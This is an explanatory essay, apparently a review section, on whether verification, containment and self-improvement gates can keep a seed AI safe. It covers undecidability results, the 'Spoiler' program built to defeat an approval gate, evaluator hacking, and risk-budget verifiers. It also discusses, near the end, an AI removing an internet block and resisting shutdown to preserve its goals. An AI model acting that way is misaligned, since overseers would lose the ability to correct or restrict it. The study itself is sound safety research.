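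A deadline makes the question decidable, but not always quick to answer. If a program will run for only an hour, a checker can run a copy in a sealed environment for an hour and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any answer that arrives well before the deadline is wrong.

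Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about language models that can run code. If memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can determine whether such a system is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

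### What a reliable checker has to reject

A checker can be useful without being right about every program. Designers who care most about safety could use one that is "sound" but "incomplete", meaning that it never accepts an unsafe program but may reject some that it should have accepted.

Halting gives an exact example of what soundness costs. Suppose a checker approves programs that take a whole number and return a whole number, and that every program it approves halts on every input. Run the checker on every possible program text, starting with the shortest, and number the approved programs from 0. Then define a function:

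f(n) = (output of program *n* on input *n*) + 1

For example, the list might begin like this:

| Number | What the program does | Output on its own number | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always returns 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | doubles its input | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | squares its input | 4 | 5 |

It is easy to write a program for f. Given *n*, it finds the *n*th approved program, runs it on *n* and adds 1. This program always halts, because every program on the list does. But f cannot be on the list. If it were program 7, its output on input 7 would have to be one more than itself. (If the list were finite, it would leave out even more.)

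The checker must therefore reject a program that meets the requirement. Rewriting that program won't help, because no approved program computes f. If we add f to the list, we can construct another function in the same way that the longer list omits. In this sense, any sound and checkable restriction to programs that halt excludes some capability.

#### Languages in which every program halts

Some programming languages impose this restriction. *Total Functional Programming* (Turner, 2004) proposes rules under which no program can run forever and every function must handle every possible input. A blog summary of the proposal, also titled *Total functional programming*, explains that 0/0 equals 0 and that a function returning the first item of a list needs a default answer for an empty list. Languages of this kind usually let a function call itself only on a smaller part of its input, so the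 calls must eventually end.

The summary lists two disadvantages: the language can no longer express every possible computation, and nobody can use it to write an operating system, which has to run until someone switches it off. Turner's remedy for the second is "codata", which allows endless sequences as long as the program produces each item in a finite time. An operating system can then respond to one request after another without any single response taking forever. An AI agent could work the same way.

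Most users would lose very little. Adding a counter that stops a program after 10³⁰ steps guarantees that it halts, but a computer that performs a billion steps per second would take about 32 trillion years to reach that limit. Until then, the limited program gives the same answers as the original. Even f has a limited version that is correct whenever f would have finished within the limit. The restriction does remove some functions completely, but a seed AI might never need them.

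The main drawback in practice is inconvenience. A language's checker may reject a program that does halt if it can't verify this, and the programmer then has to rewrite the program or supply a proof. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, describes languages in which each program comes with a proof that it halts. Finding such a proof may take ingenuity, but a computer can check it quickly.

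#### Safe programs that a checker misses

A sound safety checker also has to miss some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound checker can't certify this program, because the program would then open the safe and be unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, so designers can't solve the problem by writing a longer checker. The same limit applies to a gate that checks a seed AI's changes to itself.

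The program in this example does nothing useful, so rejecting it does little harm. Designers could add the same search to a capable AI, and a sound checker would have to reject that AI too. Without the search, the AI would behave the same way and might pass. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the problem comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a system that might look for ways to get past its checker.

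### Proving that one design is safe

Designers don't need to check every possible program, because they can choose which one to build. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge makes this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, even though no checker can predict what every program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

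Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, so checking the machine means checking all of those programs. They accept that engineers can prove some software correct, such as train-scheduling systems, but only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be so restricted.

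CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that even an AI that outperforms humans at every task they routinely face would not need to run them. It adds that such an AI might still be hard to predict in practice, because complex programs often have unintended consequences.

This reply may include an unnecessary concession. Even if an AI can run any program, its designers may be able to prove that none of those programs can affect the outside world in a particular way. The proof about HaltHarm relies on this possibility. T can be any program, but Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T harms nobody, because T is isolated from the outside world.

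For the AI whose only output is a lamp, an engineer could examine the lamp and its wiring and show that the lamp never sends more than one bit a day, without knowing anything about the programs the AI runs. But the engineer could not show that the lamp's signals will never lead to someone's death, because that depends on what the AI computes and how people use the answers. Undecidability is therefore a much greater obstacle to proving broad safety conditions than to proving narrow ones that hold for every program the AI could run.

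Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment, under which a strategy must never stop a harmless program. A designer might accept a strategy that stopped some harmless programs.

They conclude that, in practice, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gives the same advice and calls the containment problem "fundamentally unsolvable". But a checker can err either by approving a harmful program or by rejecting a harmless one, and a sound checker makes only the second, safer kind of error. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that theorems of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. The theorems do rule them out for a test that has to classify every program, but not for a proof about one design.

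### Building a system from proven parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends designing an AI to be provably safe, instead of building it first and trying to check its safety afterwards. The method starts with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, and combines them only in ways that preserve it. This produces infinitely many systems with the property, although it leaves out many other safe systems.

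One of their constructions is an output filter. A "judge" program examines each output before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the filter replaces it with a dummy output that the judge accepts. For example, if a model estimating the probability that a picture shows a cat returns 1.3, a filter that limits outputs to between 0 and 1 would change this to 1.

The proof does not require understanding the model. By contrast, testing the model on every possible input is usually hopeless. An input of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

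The model has to halt, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. This is easy to ensure for a language model, which does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text and can have a limit on the length of its answer. But Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls such a model in a loop may run forever. They suggest a counter that halts the agent after a set number of steps. This limits how long a project the agent can carry out. A designer could instead let the agent run indefinitely and have the judge examine each output separately, but the judge might then miss harm that builds up over many outputs.

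As with a perfect safety filter, the guarantee does not depend on the model's intelligence. If there is a superintelligent program that always halts, putting it behind the filter produces a system that is provably safe by the judge's standard, even if nobody knows in advance which program that is.

Whether the filtered system is still superintelligent depends on what the judge rejects. If the judge accepts every output the model would have produced anyway, the system loses only the time needed for judging. If it rejects everything it can't evaluate, users may receive little except dummy outputs. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. As with safety filters, defining one is much harder for broad conditions than for narrow ones.

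Designers also have to prove that the connections between parts are safe. Franco and Gershenson argue that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together. For example, one agent might be able to read a confidential file but have no internet access, while another can post online but has no access to the file. Together, they could leak it. This is consistent with Melo and colleagues, who require every combination to preserve safety, but it makes their method harder to use.

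### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard it is to predict even small programs. The programs are Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A machine with more states can follow more complicated rules. The aim is to find the most a machine with a given number of states can do before it halts, starting from a blank tape. To be sure of the answer, someone has to work out which machines never halt.

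When the preprint appeared in 2016, nobody had solved the problem for five states. A five-state machine discovered in 1989 halts after 47,176,870 steps. Researchers suspected that this was the record, but about 40 other machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did. In 1990 one expert had predicted that nobody would ever prove the record.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which an online collaboration completed in 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant variations, the collaborators had to determine the behaviour of 181,385,789 machines. No single method can do this for all Turing machines, so they wrote many programs that each worked for a large family of machines. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating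 pattern, so nobody could have found the answer by watching it run. The collaborators wrote the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every logical step.

So a problem with no general solution may still be solvable in every case people care about. AI designers also have an advantage over the busy beaver researchers, who had to deal with every five-state machine, however strange. Designers can choose a system whose behaviour is easier to prove things about.

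But these machines are tiny compared with any modern AI, and proofs become much harder with just one more state. A six-state machine called Antihydra halts only if a certain sequence of numbers ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By one estimate, the chance is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved it won't happen. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

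The estimate of Antihydra's odds treats the sequence as if it were random. Most engineers would accept those odds for a safety system, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does. A similar estimate for an AI could be badly wrong if the AI were searching for the one action its designers considered extremely unlikely.

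### Proving that a system will be capable

A proof that a system is safe does not show that it can become superintelligent. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) found a limit on proofs of capability that is in some ways stricter than the limits on proofs of safety.

Legg considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He asked what it would take to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits, meaning every sequence that a program of at most *n* bits can generate.

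Any such predictor must itself be complex, with a shortest program of roughly *n* bits or more. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess, so the predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor must fail on some simple sequence.

Legg then proves that, beyond some value of *n*, nobody can prove that any particular predictor meets this standard. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs from a consistent set of mathematical axioms until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits. It then prints that predictor. Specifying the number one million takes only about 20 bits, plus a little overhead, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If the search succeeded, this short program would be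 a short description of the predictor. But every predictor that meets the standard has a complexity of about a million bits or more, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit appears when *n* is around 1,000.

The predictors do exist. Legg gives a recipe for one, and the only unknown it needs is the number of programs of up to *n* bits that generate endless sequences. That number has finitely many possible values, so in principle someone could write a predictor for each. At least one would meet the standard, but for a large enough *n* no proof could show which.

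Legg extends these results to agents that learn from rewards, because such agents have to predict which actions will bring rewards. The problem also affects unrestricted systems, so adding a safety restriction does not cause it.

Safety proofs face a milder limit than Legg's, which applies to every predictor beyond the threshold. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed, sound verifier can certify every safe system if systems can be arbitrarily complex. But a verifier can still certify some systems at every level of complexity. For example, it could approve every program that has no means of opening the safe, however complicated the program is otherwise.

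However, a superintelligence would not have to meet Legg's standard. Legg shows that sequences that require complex predictors are practically impossible to compute. He also describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, once *n* is large enough. This predictor would be useless in practice, because after only 100 symbols it could need about 10⁶⁰ steps to make its next guess. But it shows that very general ability can be proved if the standard leaves out sequences that nobody could ever generate. No one has proved that a system of practical speed will greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.

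Designers might be able to prove the weaker claim that a restriction does not reduce the capability the system would otherwise have had. For example, if a program has no code for using a certain port, disconnecting the port will not change what the program does. The theorem about perfect safety filters similarly compares a filtered learner with the best safe policy. Neither proof shows how capable the system will become, and designers may have to run it to find out.

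## Does approving only safe self-changes stop a system from improving?

Even if designers have to run a seed AI to find out how capable it will become, they can still check each change it proposes to make to itself. An automatic gate that checks these changes can accept a bad one or reject a good one. It can keep out every bad change by rejecting everything, but then the system never improves. If it accepts everything to avoid rejecting a good change, it also lets in every bad one.

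### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete. A sound gate accepts only replacements that score higher than the current agent, and a complete gate accepts all of them. The agent and its proposed replacement are treated as programs, and the gate reads both and must always reach a decision. The score may be something no computer can calculate, such as how well a program would do over an unlimited future.

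The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually prints 1 and stops. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current agent prints 0, so it scores 0, and somebody proposes to replace it with a program called Spoiler, which works as follows:

1. Spoiler runs the gate on the current agent and on Spoiler's own text.
2. If the gate accepts Spoiler, Spoiler prints 0.
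3. If the gate rejects Spoiler, Spoiler prints 1.

If the gate accepts Spoiler, the gate is not sound, because Spoiler is then no better than the current agent. If the gate rejects Spoiler, the gate is not complete, because Spoiler is then an improvement. Spoiler can contain a copy of the gate because the gate is itself a program, and a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can use its own text.

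The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some possible program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues accept that this nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add an explicit example, Spoiler, a program that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They see Spoiler as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a system learns what its evaluator rewards and produces that instead of what the designers wanted.

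### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A gate's task might be easier if it only had to pick one improvement from a list of proposals, when the list contains any, instead of judging every proposal. The gate may also be allowed to read the program that generates the list.

Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. Suppose the first proposal is a program that prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of the current agent. If the gate picks the first proposal, that program prints 0 and fails. If it picks a copy, it gains nothing. If it picks nothing, it misses the first proposal, which then scores 1.

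Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and makes the right decision at least two-thirds of the time for every possible change. A computer could work through every sequence of coin flips and take the more common decision. The result would be a gate that is always right, which cannot exist.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes Spoiler harder to write, but the program that defeats the gate still exists. The secrecy also weakens over time, because the proposing system learns something about the gate whenever the gate accepts or rejects a change. Giving the gate a memory only changes which program defeats it at a given moment.

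The theorems do not cover a gate that uses input from a person. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest that designers base some decisions on something outside the automatic loop, but the proofs do not show that a person would judge better.

### Setting limits in advance

Ordinary testing avoids the problem by setting limits. A gate can test a fixed number of proposals, allow a fixed time for generating each one, and score each on what it does within a fixed number of steps. It runs them all and picks one that scores higher than the current agent. Moser and colleagues prove that, as measured by this time-limited score, the gate never accepts a non-improvement and never misses an improvement within its limits.

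Spoiler no longer works because it has to run the gate before it prints anything. The gate runs every proposal for up to the full time limit, so Spoiler runs out of time and scores 0, and the gate correctly rejects it. The limits can grow as the system improves, provided the gate can calculate them before it starts testing.

However, the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that raise this score every time while making the system worse. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

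| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each new version solves one more task quickly but loses the ability to solve another at all. The gate accepts all five changes, leaving the system able to solve half as many tasks as before, even though nobody is trying to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such losses could build up if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

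#### Accepting only proven improvements

Designers can also keep the true score and accept that the gate will reject some good changes. The gate could require each change to come with a proof that the new version is better, and a simple program can check that proof. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will help.

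Such a gate is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. To prove that a new version scores higher, the gate must also prove that the current one scores 0. If the current version scores 0 because it runs forever, that may be impossible to prove.

This limit may not stop a seed AI from improving. A gate that misses infinitely many improvements can still accept infinitely many others, just as removing every odd number from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many even ones. The theorem does not show whether the missed improvements include any that the system needs to become superintelligent.

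### Improvement is not the same as safety

Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements, but an improvement in their sense can still be harmful. If the score counts only solved tasks, a sound gate could accept a version that solves more tasks and also sends messages through a forbidden port. A safety gate would have to reject that version, but it could accept a harmless change that improves nothing.

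The argument about Spoiler also applies to safety. Pérez-Acle's program, which opens the safe only if it finds a certificate of its own safety, creates much the same problem for a safety gate.

Neither program can trap a gate if the safety condition holds no matter what the software does. For example, if a thick wall blocks all radio signals, a gate that enforces a ban on them can accept every change to the software and needs to reject only changes to the wall.

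Time limits are a problem here too. A gate that tests each new version for an hour can show only that the version does no harm in that hour. Each accepted version could be safer than the last during the first hour but more dangerous afterwards.

### A budget for risk

Designers might settle for a gate that makes a few mistakes. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint, Scrivens (2026) examines what the consequences would be over a long series of changes.

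At step *n*, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ (the "true positive rate") be the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite

If the first condition holds, there is some chance that the gate will never accept an unsafe change, however long the process runs. If the second holds, the gate will keep accepting safe changes.

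Scrivens's main result concerns classifiers, which measure some features of each proposed change and decide from those. Safe and unsafe changes usually overlap, meaning that the same measurements could come from either. Under certain conditions on this overlap, every classifier satisfies

TPR ≤ *C* × δ^β

where *C* and β depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that the measurements follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. The inequality then holds with *C* = 2.72 and β = 2/3, so making the gate a thousand times less likely to accept an unsafe change lowers the limit on accepting safe ones a hundredfold.

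Suppose the designers allow a 1% risk at the first step, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth of it at the third and so on. The risks add up to about 1.6%. The limits on TPR add up to about 0.45, so the gate would accept fewer than one change on average over infinitely many steps, even if every proposed change were safe. Scrivens proves that the total TPR is finite whenever the risk falls at least as fast as 1/*n*ᵖ for some *p* greater than 1.

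#### Why a classifier accepts only 87 changes in a million

If the number of steps is finite, there is an exact limit. Suppose a system proposes a million changes, the separation is 1, and the risks may add up to 1. The best strategy spreads the risk evenly, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of accepting an unsafe change at each step.

To accept only one in a million unsafe changes, the classifier has to set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average for unsafe changes. That threshold is 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, so the classifier accepts only about 87 in a million of those. Scrivens compares this with a "verifier", a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. A verifier that could prove the safety of half of all safe changes would accept 500,000 in a million.

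| Proposed changes | Most that a classifier can accept | Accepted by a verifier that passes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 18 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 55 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

These figures assume that every proposed change is safe. If only half were safe, the classifier would accept at most about 44 in a million. Allowing a total risk of 1 is also lenient, because if every proposal were unsafe, the classifier would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. Cutting the total risk to 0.01 would reduce that chance to about 1%, but the classifier could then accept only about two safe changes in a million.

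However, the classifier's limit rises without bound as the number of steps grows, so a fixed risk budget slows improvement but never completely stops it. How much the slowdown matters depends on how large the changes are, since eighty-seven major redesigns could turn a weak system into a very strong one.

#### When the limits do not apply

The proof that total acceptance is finite fails if the allowed risk falls very slowly, for instance as 1/(*n* × (ln *n*)²). Scrivens acknowledges that a classifier might then meet both conditions, although the limits for a finite number of steps still hold. The basic result also assumes that the mixture of safe and unsafe proposals stays the same. A seed AI that is learning would probably change what it proposes, and Scrivens can extend the result to changing mixtures only under stricter conditions.

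None of the limits apply if the measurements perfectly separate safe changes from unsafe ones. They may not apply if the system chooses from a finite list of changes, because designers might be able to sort the whole list. If every possible change is far from causing danger, the designers do not need a gate.

Designers can also restrict the system in advance, perhaps with a safety seed, to a kind of change for which safe and unsafe cases do not overlap. For example, if a rule let the system edit its planning software but not its network driver, it would be easy to tell whether a change affects the driver. A small initial restriction could therefore let a gate accept many more changes later.

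### How the verifier works

Scrivens's verifier starts from a version of the system that engineers have already checked. Suppose this version steers a robot that always stays at least a distance *m* from any obstacle. Suppose also that changing the system's parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) by an amount *x* can shift the robot's path by at most *L* × *x*. Any new version whose parameters differ from the original by less than

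*r* = *m* / *L*

must then be safe, because the path cannot shift far enough to reach an obstacle. The safe versions form a ball of radius *r* around the original, and the gate only has to measure a distance.

A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), tested this on a simulated robot with 240 parameters and three obstacles. The margin *m* was 0.326 and the estimate of *L* was 44.57, which gave a radius of about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes the system proposed, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a full simulation.

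All eighteen classifiers that Scrivens tried on the robot did much worse. One accepted 42% of safe changes but also 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep neural network labelled all its training examples correctly and still accepted many unsafe changes in the test.

These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Most of the classifiers used a fixed threshold, and any fixed chance of error, however small, adds up to an infinite total risk. To test the theorem's central claim, Scrivens would have had to make the classifiers stricter over time and measure how many safe changes they still accepted.

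#### Verifiers are classifiers with better information

Scrivens concludes that designers should build gates on verification rather than classification, but the difference is less fundamental than this suggests. Like a classifier, the ball verifier measures a feature of each change, in this case its distance from the original version, and applies a threshold. A classifier using the same feature could make exactly the same decisions.

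The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features the gate measures, and the ball contains no unsafe changes. Scrivens defines classifiers as working from a small number of features, while the verifier reads every parameter and relies on earlier work to establish *m* and *L*. The theorem therefore shows what is lost by deciding from ambiguous evidence. It does not show that learning from examples cannot work or that anything called a verifier will do better.

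#### The changes were much smaller

The comparison between 87 and 500,000 also depends on the size of the changes. To get the verifier to accept about half of all random changes to the robot, Scrivens had to reduce their typical size to 0.00033 per parameter. The changes given to the robot's classifiers were about 0.01, or 30 times as large. At that size the verifier would accept fewer than one change in a million, and in a direct comparison over 200 steps it accepted none.

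Out of a million changes of the larger size, this verifier would therefore accept less than one on average, instead of 500,000. Classifiers might not accept many more of these large changes. In three other simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations between 0.06 and 0.09. The formula that gives 87 for a separation of 1 gives less than 2 for these.

The same comparison included a gate that simulated each proposed change in full. It accepted no unsafe changes and more than a third of the safe ones, even at the larger size. Designers may be able to accept bigger changes if they put more work into checking each one, although full simulation is possible only when they can simulate everything that matters.

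### Do endless small changes add up to growing intelligence?

Scrivens's second condition counts accepted changes, whether or not they improve the system. A system would satisfy it by switching forever between two equally good versions, or by changing forever while staying inside one small ball.

The ball also limits how much the system can improve. The robot is safe because its path stays close to the original, which also keeps it from finding a very different and much better one. When Scrivens searched for the best version inside a ball, performance rose by only about 3%. By then the search had used 95% of the radius, so accepting thousands more changes would have achieved very little.

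To go further, Scrivens used a procedure called ball chaining, which takes the best version found so far, checks it in full, measures its margin and draws a new ball around it. With a simulated robot arm and no obstacles, ten balls in a row took the system about 17 times as far as the first ball's radius, and its reward kept rising. Safety in this task meant earning more than a minimum reward, so every improvement also widened the margin.

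With obstacles added, however, the reward in a typical run rose from −11.8 to −9.8 over the first six balls and then stopped rising. The margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, and the radius fell to 0.005. Scrivens expects this when a system improves by moving towards the edge of what is safe. The gate was rejecting the most valuable safe options because they were close to danger, as the filter did when it closed the cell next to the slope. In one of the five runs, the gate also accepted six unsafe versions out of 400. Scrivens had estimated *L* from samples in these runs instead of proving a limit on it, so the guarantee depended on the accuracy of the estimate.

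How much a system can safely change itself depends on how strongly the changes affect the safety condition. Scrivens found that when the system changed only the time constants in the robot's controller, which set how quickly it reacts, the safe radius was 37 times as large. If a change has no effect on the safety condition, *L* is 0 and the change can be any size. For example, the AI with the lamp could rewrite all its software without exceeding one bit a day, so a gate for that condition would not limit its intelligence.

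If the condition is broad, such as never contributing to anyone's death, almost any new ability might affect whether the system meets it. The balls would be small, so the system would have to move through many of them to become much more capable. Each move requires a full safety check of a system more capable than the last. Whether the system could become superintelligent would depend mostly on whether people could keep carrying out those checks.

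### Tests on language models

Scrivens also tried the ball verifier on language models, which have far more parameters than the robots. The first was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Scrivens added 147,456 parameters and let only these change.

In this test, "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its level after training. The gate therefore protected one of the model's abilities rather than preventing harm. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe by this measure, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes, which matches 50 of the 142 safe changes sampled. Sampling more changes outside the ball would have lowered this figure, so it does not measure how many useful changes the gate would accept during real training.

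The formula *m*/*L* would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. Unsafe changes appeared at distances of more than 3.8. If any of them were closer than 97, the estimate of *L* was too low, and without the cap the gate would have accepted unsafe changes.

The second test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens trained it for 200 steps and let the gate accept any step that stayed inside the current ball. The gate accepted 158. At each of the other 42, Scrivens ran a full safety check of ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. Training reduced the model's error measure by 82%.

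Scrivens then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts. The gate accepted 151 steps, almost as many as before, but the model failed 20 of the 49 full checks and was still failing at the end. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates as evidence that the gate works with any safety check. The rates also show that the gate cannot make up for a bad check, because it measures only how far the model has moved since the last one. Nobody ran the prompts on the versions that the gate accepted, so it is unclear how many would have failed.

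### A limit that helps a system learn

A gate can also reject changes that would make the system worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies systems that can change the family of models they use to learn from data.

Suppose a system has to predict "yes" or "no" from a single number. It fits a curve to its examples and predicts "yes" wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line can switch between "yes" and "no" only once. A polynomial of degree 99 can switch 99 times, so it can fit any pattern of answers to 100 different numbers, even if somebody chose the answers by flipping a coin. With that polynomial, fitting 100 examples perfectly is no evidence that the system can predict the next one. But if the system judges itself by how well it fits its examples, raising the degree will never seem to make it worse.

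Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the family of all models it could ever reach has a finite capacity. The guarantee is that, with enough examples from any fixed source, the system can probably get close to the best model in the family. A family's capacity, which statisticians call its VC dimension, is the largest number of examples for which it can fit every possible pattern of answers. For polynomials of degree *d*, it is *d* + 1.

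Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A version that contains only one model has zero capacity, but a system that can move through an endless series of such versions might eventually fit anything.

#### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a change only if it passes two tests:

1. Validation: on separate data, the new model's error rate must be lower than the old model's by at least 2ε + τ.
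2. Capacity: the new version's models must all belong to a family that the designers fixed in advance, with a capacity of at most *K*.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between a measured error rate and the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01 and the old model has a measured error rate of 0.30. The new model must have a measured rate of 0.25 or less. Even if both measurements are off by 0.02 in the worst direction, the true rate has fallen from 0.28 to 0.27.

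The two tests depend on each other. A family with a higher capacity contains more models that might do well on the validation data by luck, so ε has to be larger unless there is more data. Quadrupling the capacity without raising ε takes roughly four times as much data. Designers can therefore raise *K* as the system collects more examples, so that the system can use more complex models once it has enough evidence to choose between them.

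Each accepted change must reduce the true error rate by at least τ, so the gate can accept only finitely many. If the rate starts at 0.30 and the best model in the family has a rate of 0.10, a gate with τ = 0.01 can accept at most 20 changes. This gate fails Scrivens's standard because it eventually stops accepting changes. But those 20 changes could cut the system's errors by two-thirds, while a system that makes endless changes inside a small ball may hardly improve. The number of accepted changes is therefore a poor guide to whether a gate lets a system become more intelligent.

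#### Does a superintelligence need unlimited capacity?

By this measure, a seed AI that can write any program has unlimited capacity, so it would lose the guarantee, but it would not necessarily stop learning. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theory predicts. A system can also learn with an unlimited family of models by giving simpler ones more weight, as AIXI does, although no fixed amount of data will then be enough in every case.

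The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, but a seed AI would probably choose some of its own data and change the world it was learning about. Wang and colleagues also admit that a complicated system's capacity may be hard to calculate. A cautious estimate would keep the guarantee but might exclude models that the system needs.

Other limits on self-change can make learning impossible. In one of the paper's examples, a system has to learn a threshold, where every whole number from some point upwards gets the answer "yes" and every smaller number gets "no". This family of thresholds has a capacity of only 1, so it is very easy to learn. But a learner whose memory is fixed at 1,000 possible states can reach at most 1,000 conclusions, and there are infinitely many thresholds, so it cannot learn all of them. Every real computer has a finite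 memory, so what matters in practice is whether a cap leaves enough for the task. A safety seed that limits memory could be harmless at first and become a serious obstacle as the problems get harder.

The two-gate rule works only while the gates stay in place. A system that judges changes by their immediate benefit might gain from raising *K* or lowering τ. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the system cannot change the gates, or that every change to them preserves the limit on capacity. Whatever checks those changes also needs protection, and they do not claim to have solved this problem.

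## Would the restriction survive the system's own improvement?

A system that can rewrite all its code could remove a restriction, or the gate that protects it, but whether it would do so depends on its goals. It has a reason to copy the restriction into each new version if the restriction serves those goals, and to leave it out if the restriction gets in the way.

### Why a system might protect its goals

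Omohundro argued in 2008 that most advanced AI systems will try to preserve their goals, because an agent judges any change to itself by the goals it has now. In his example, an agent that loves books would not want to become one that enjoys burning them. The same reasoning suggests that an AI will resist shutdown, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it (quoted in Conitzer's 2026 paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*).

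Omohundro's argument that an AI will keep its goal as it improves itself helps designers only if the restriction is part of that goal. Suppose a medical AI tries to cure as many diseases as possible, and expects to cure 10 offline or 15 with the internet. Its designers install software that blocks the internet. The AI would expect a successor without the block to cure five more diseases, so by Omohundro's argument it will keep the goal and remove the block.

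Suppose the designers instead subtract 100 from the AI's score if it goes online. A successor without this penalty would go online and cure 15 diseases, which the current AI would score as 15 − 100, or −85. Staying offline scores 10, so the current AI should make sure its successor keeps the penalty.

The argument assumes that the system has definite goals and can predict what its successor will do, but a trained system may lack both. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a taste for revenge to deter others from attacking it. If the designers make a mistake in the goal, a system that protects its goals will also protect the mistake.

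### The nearest option that a rule does not forbid

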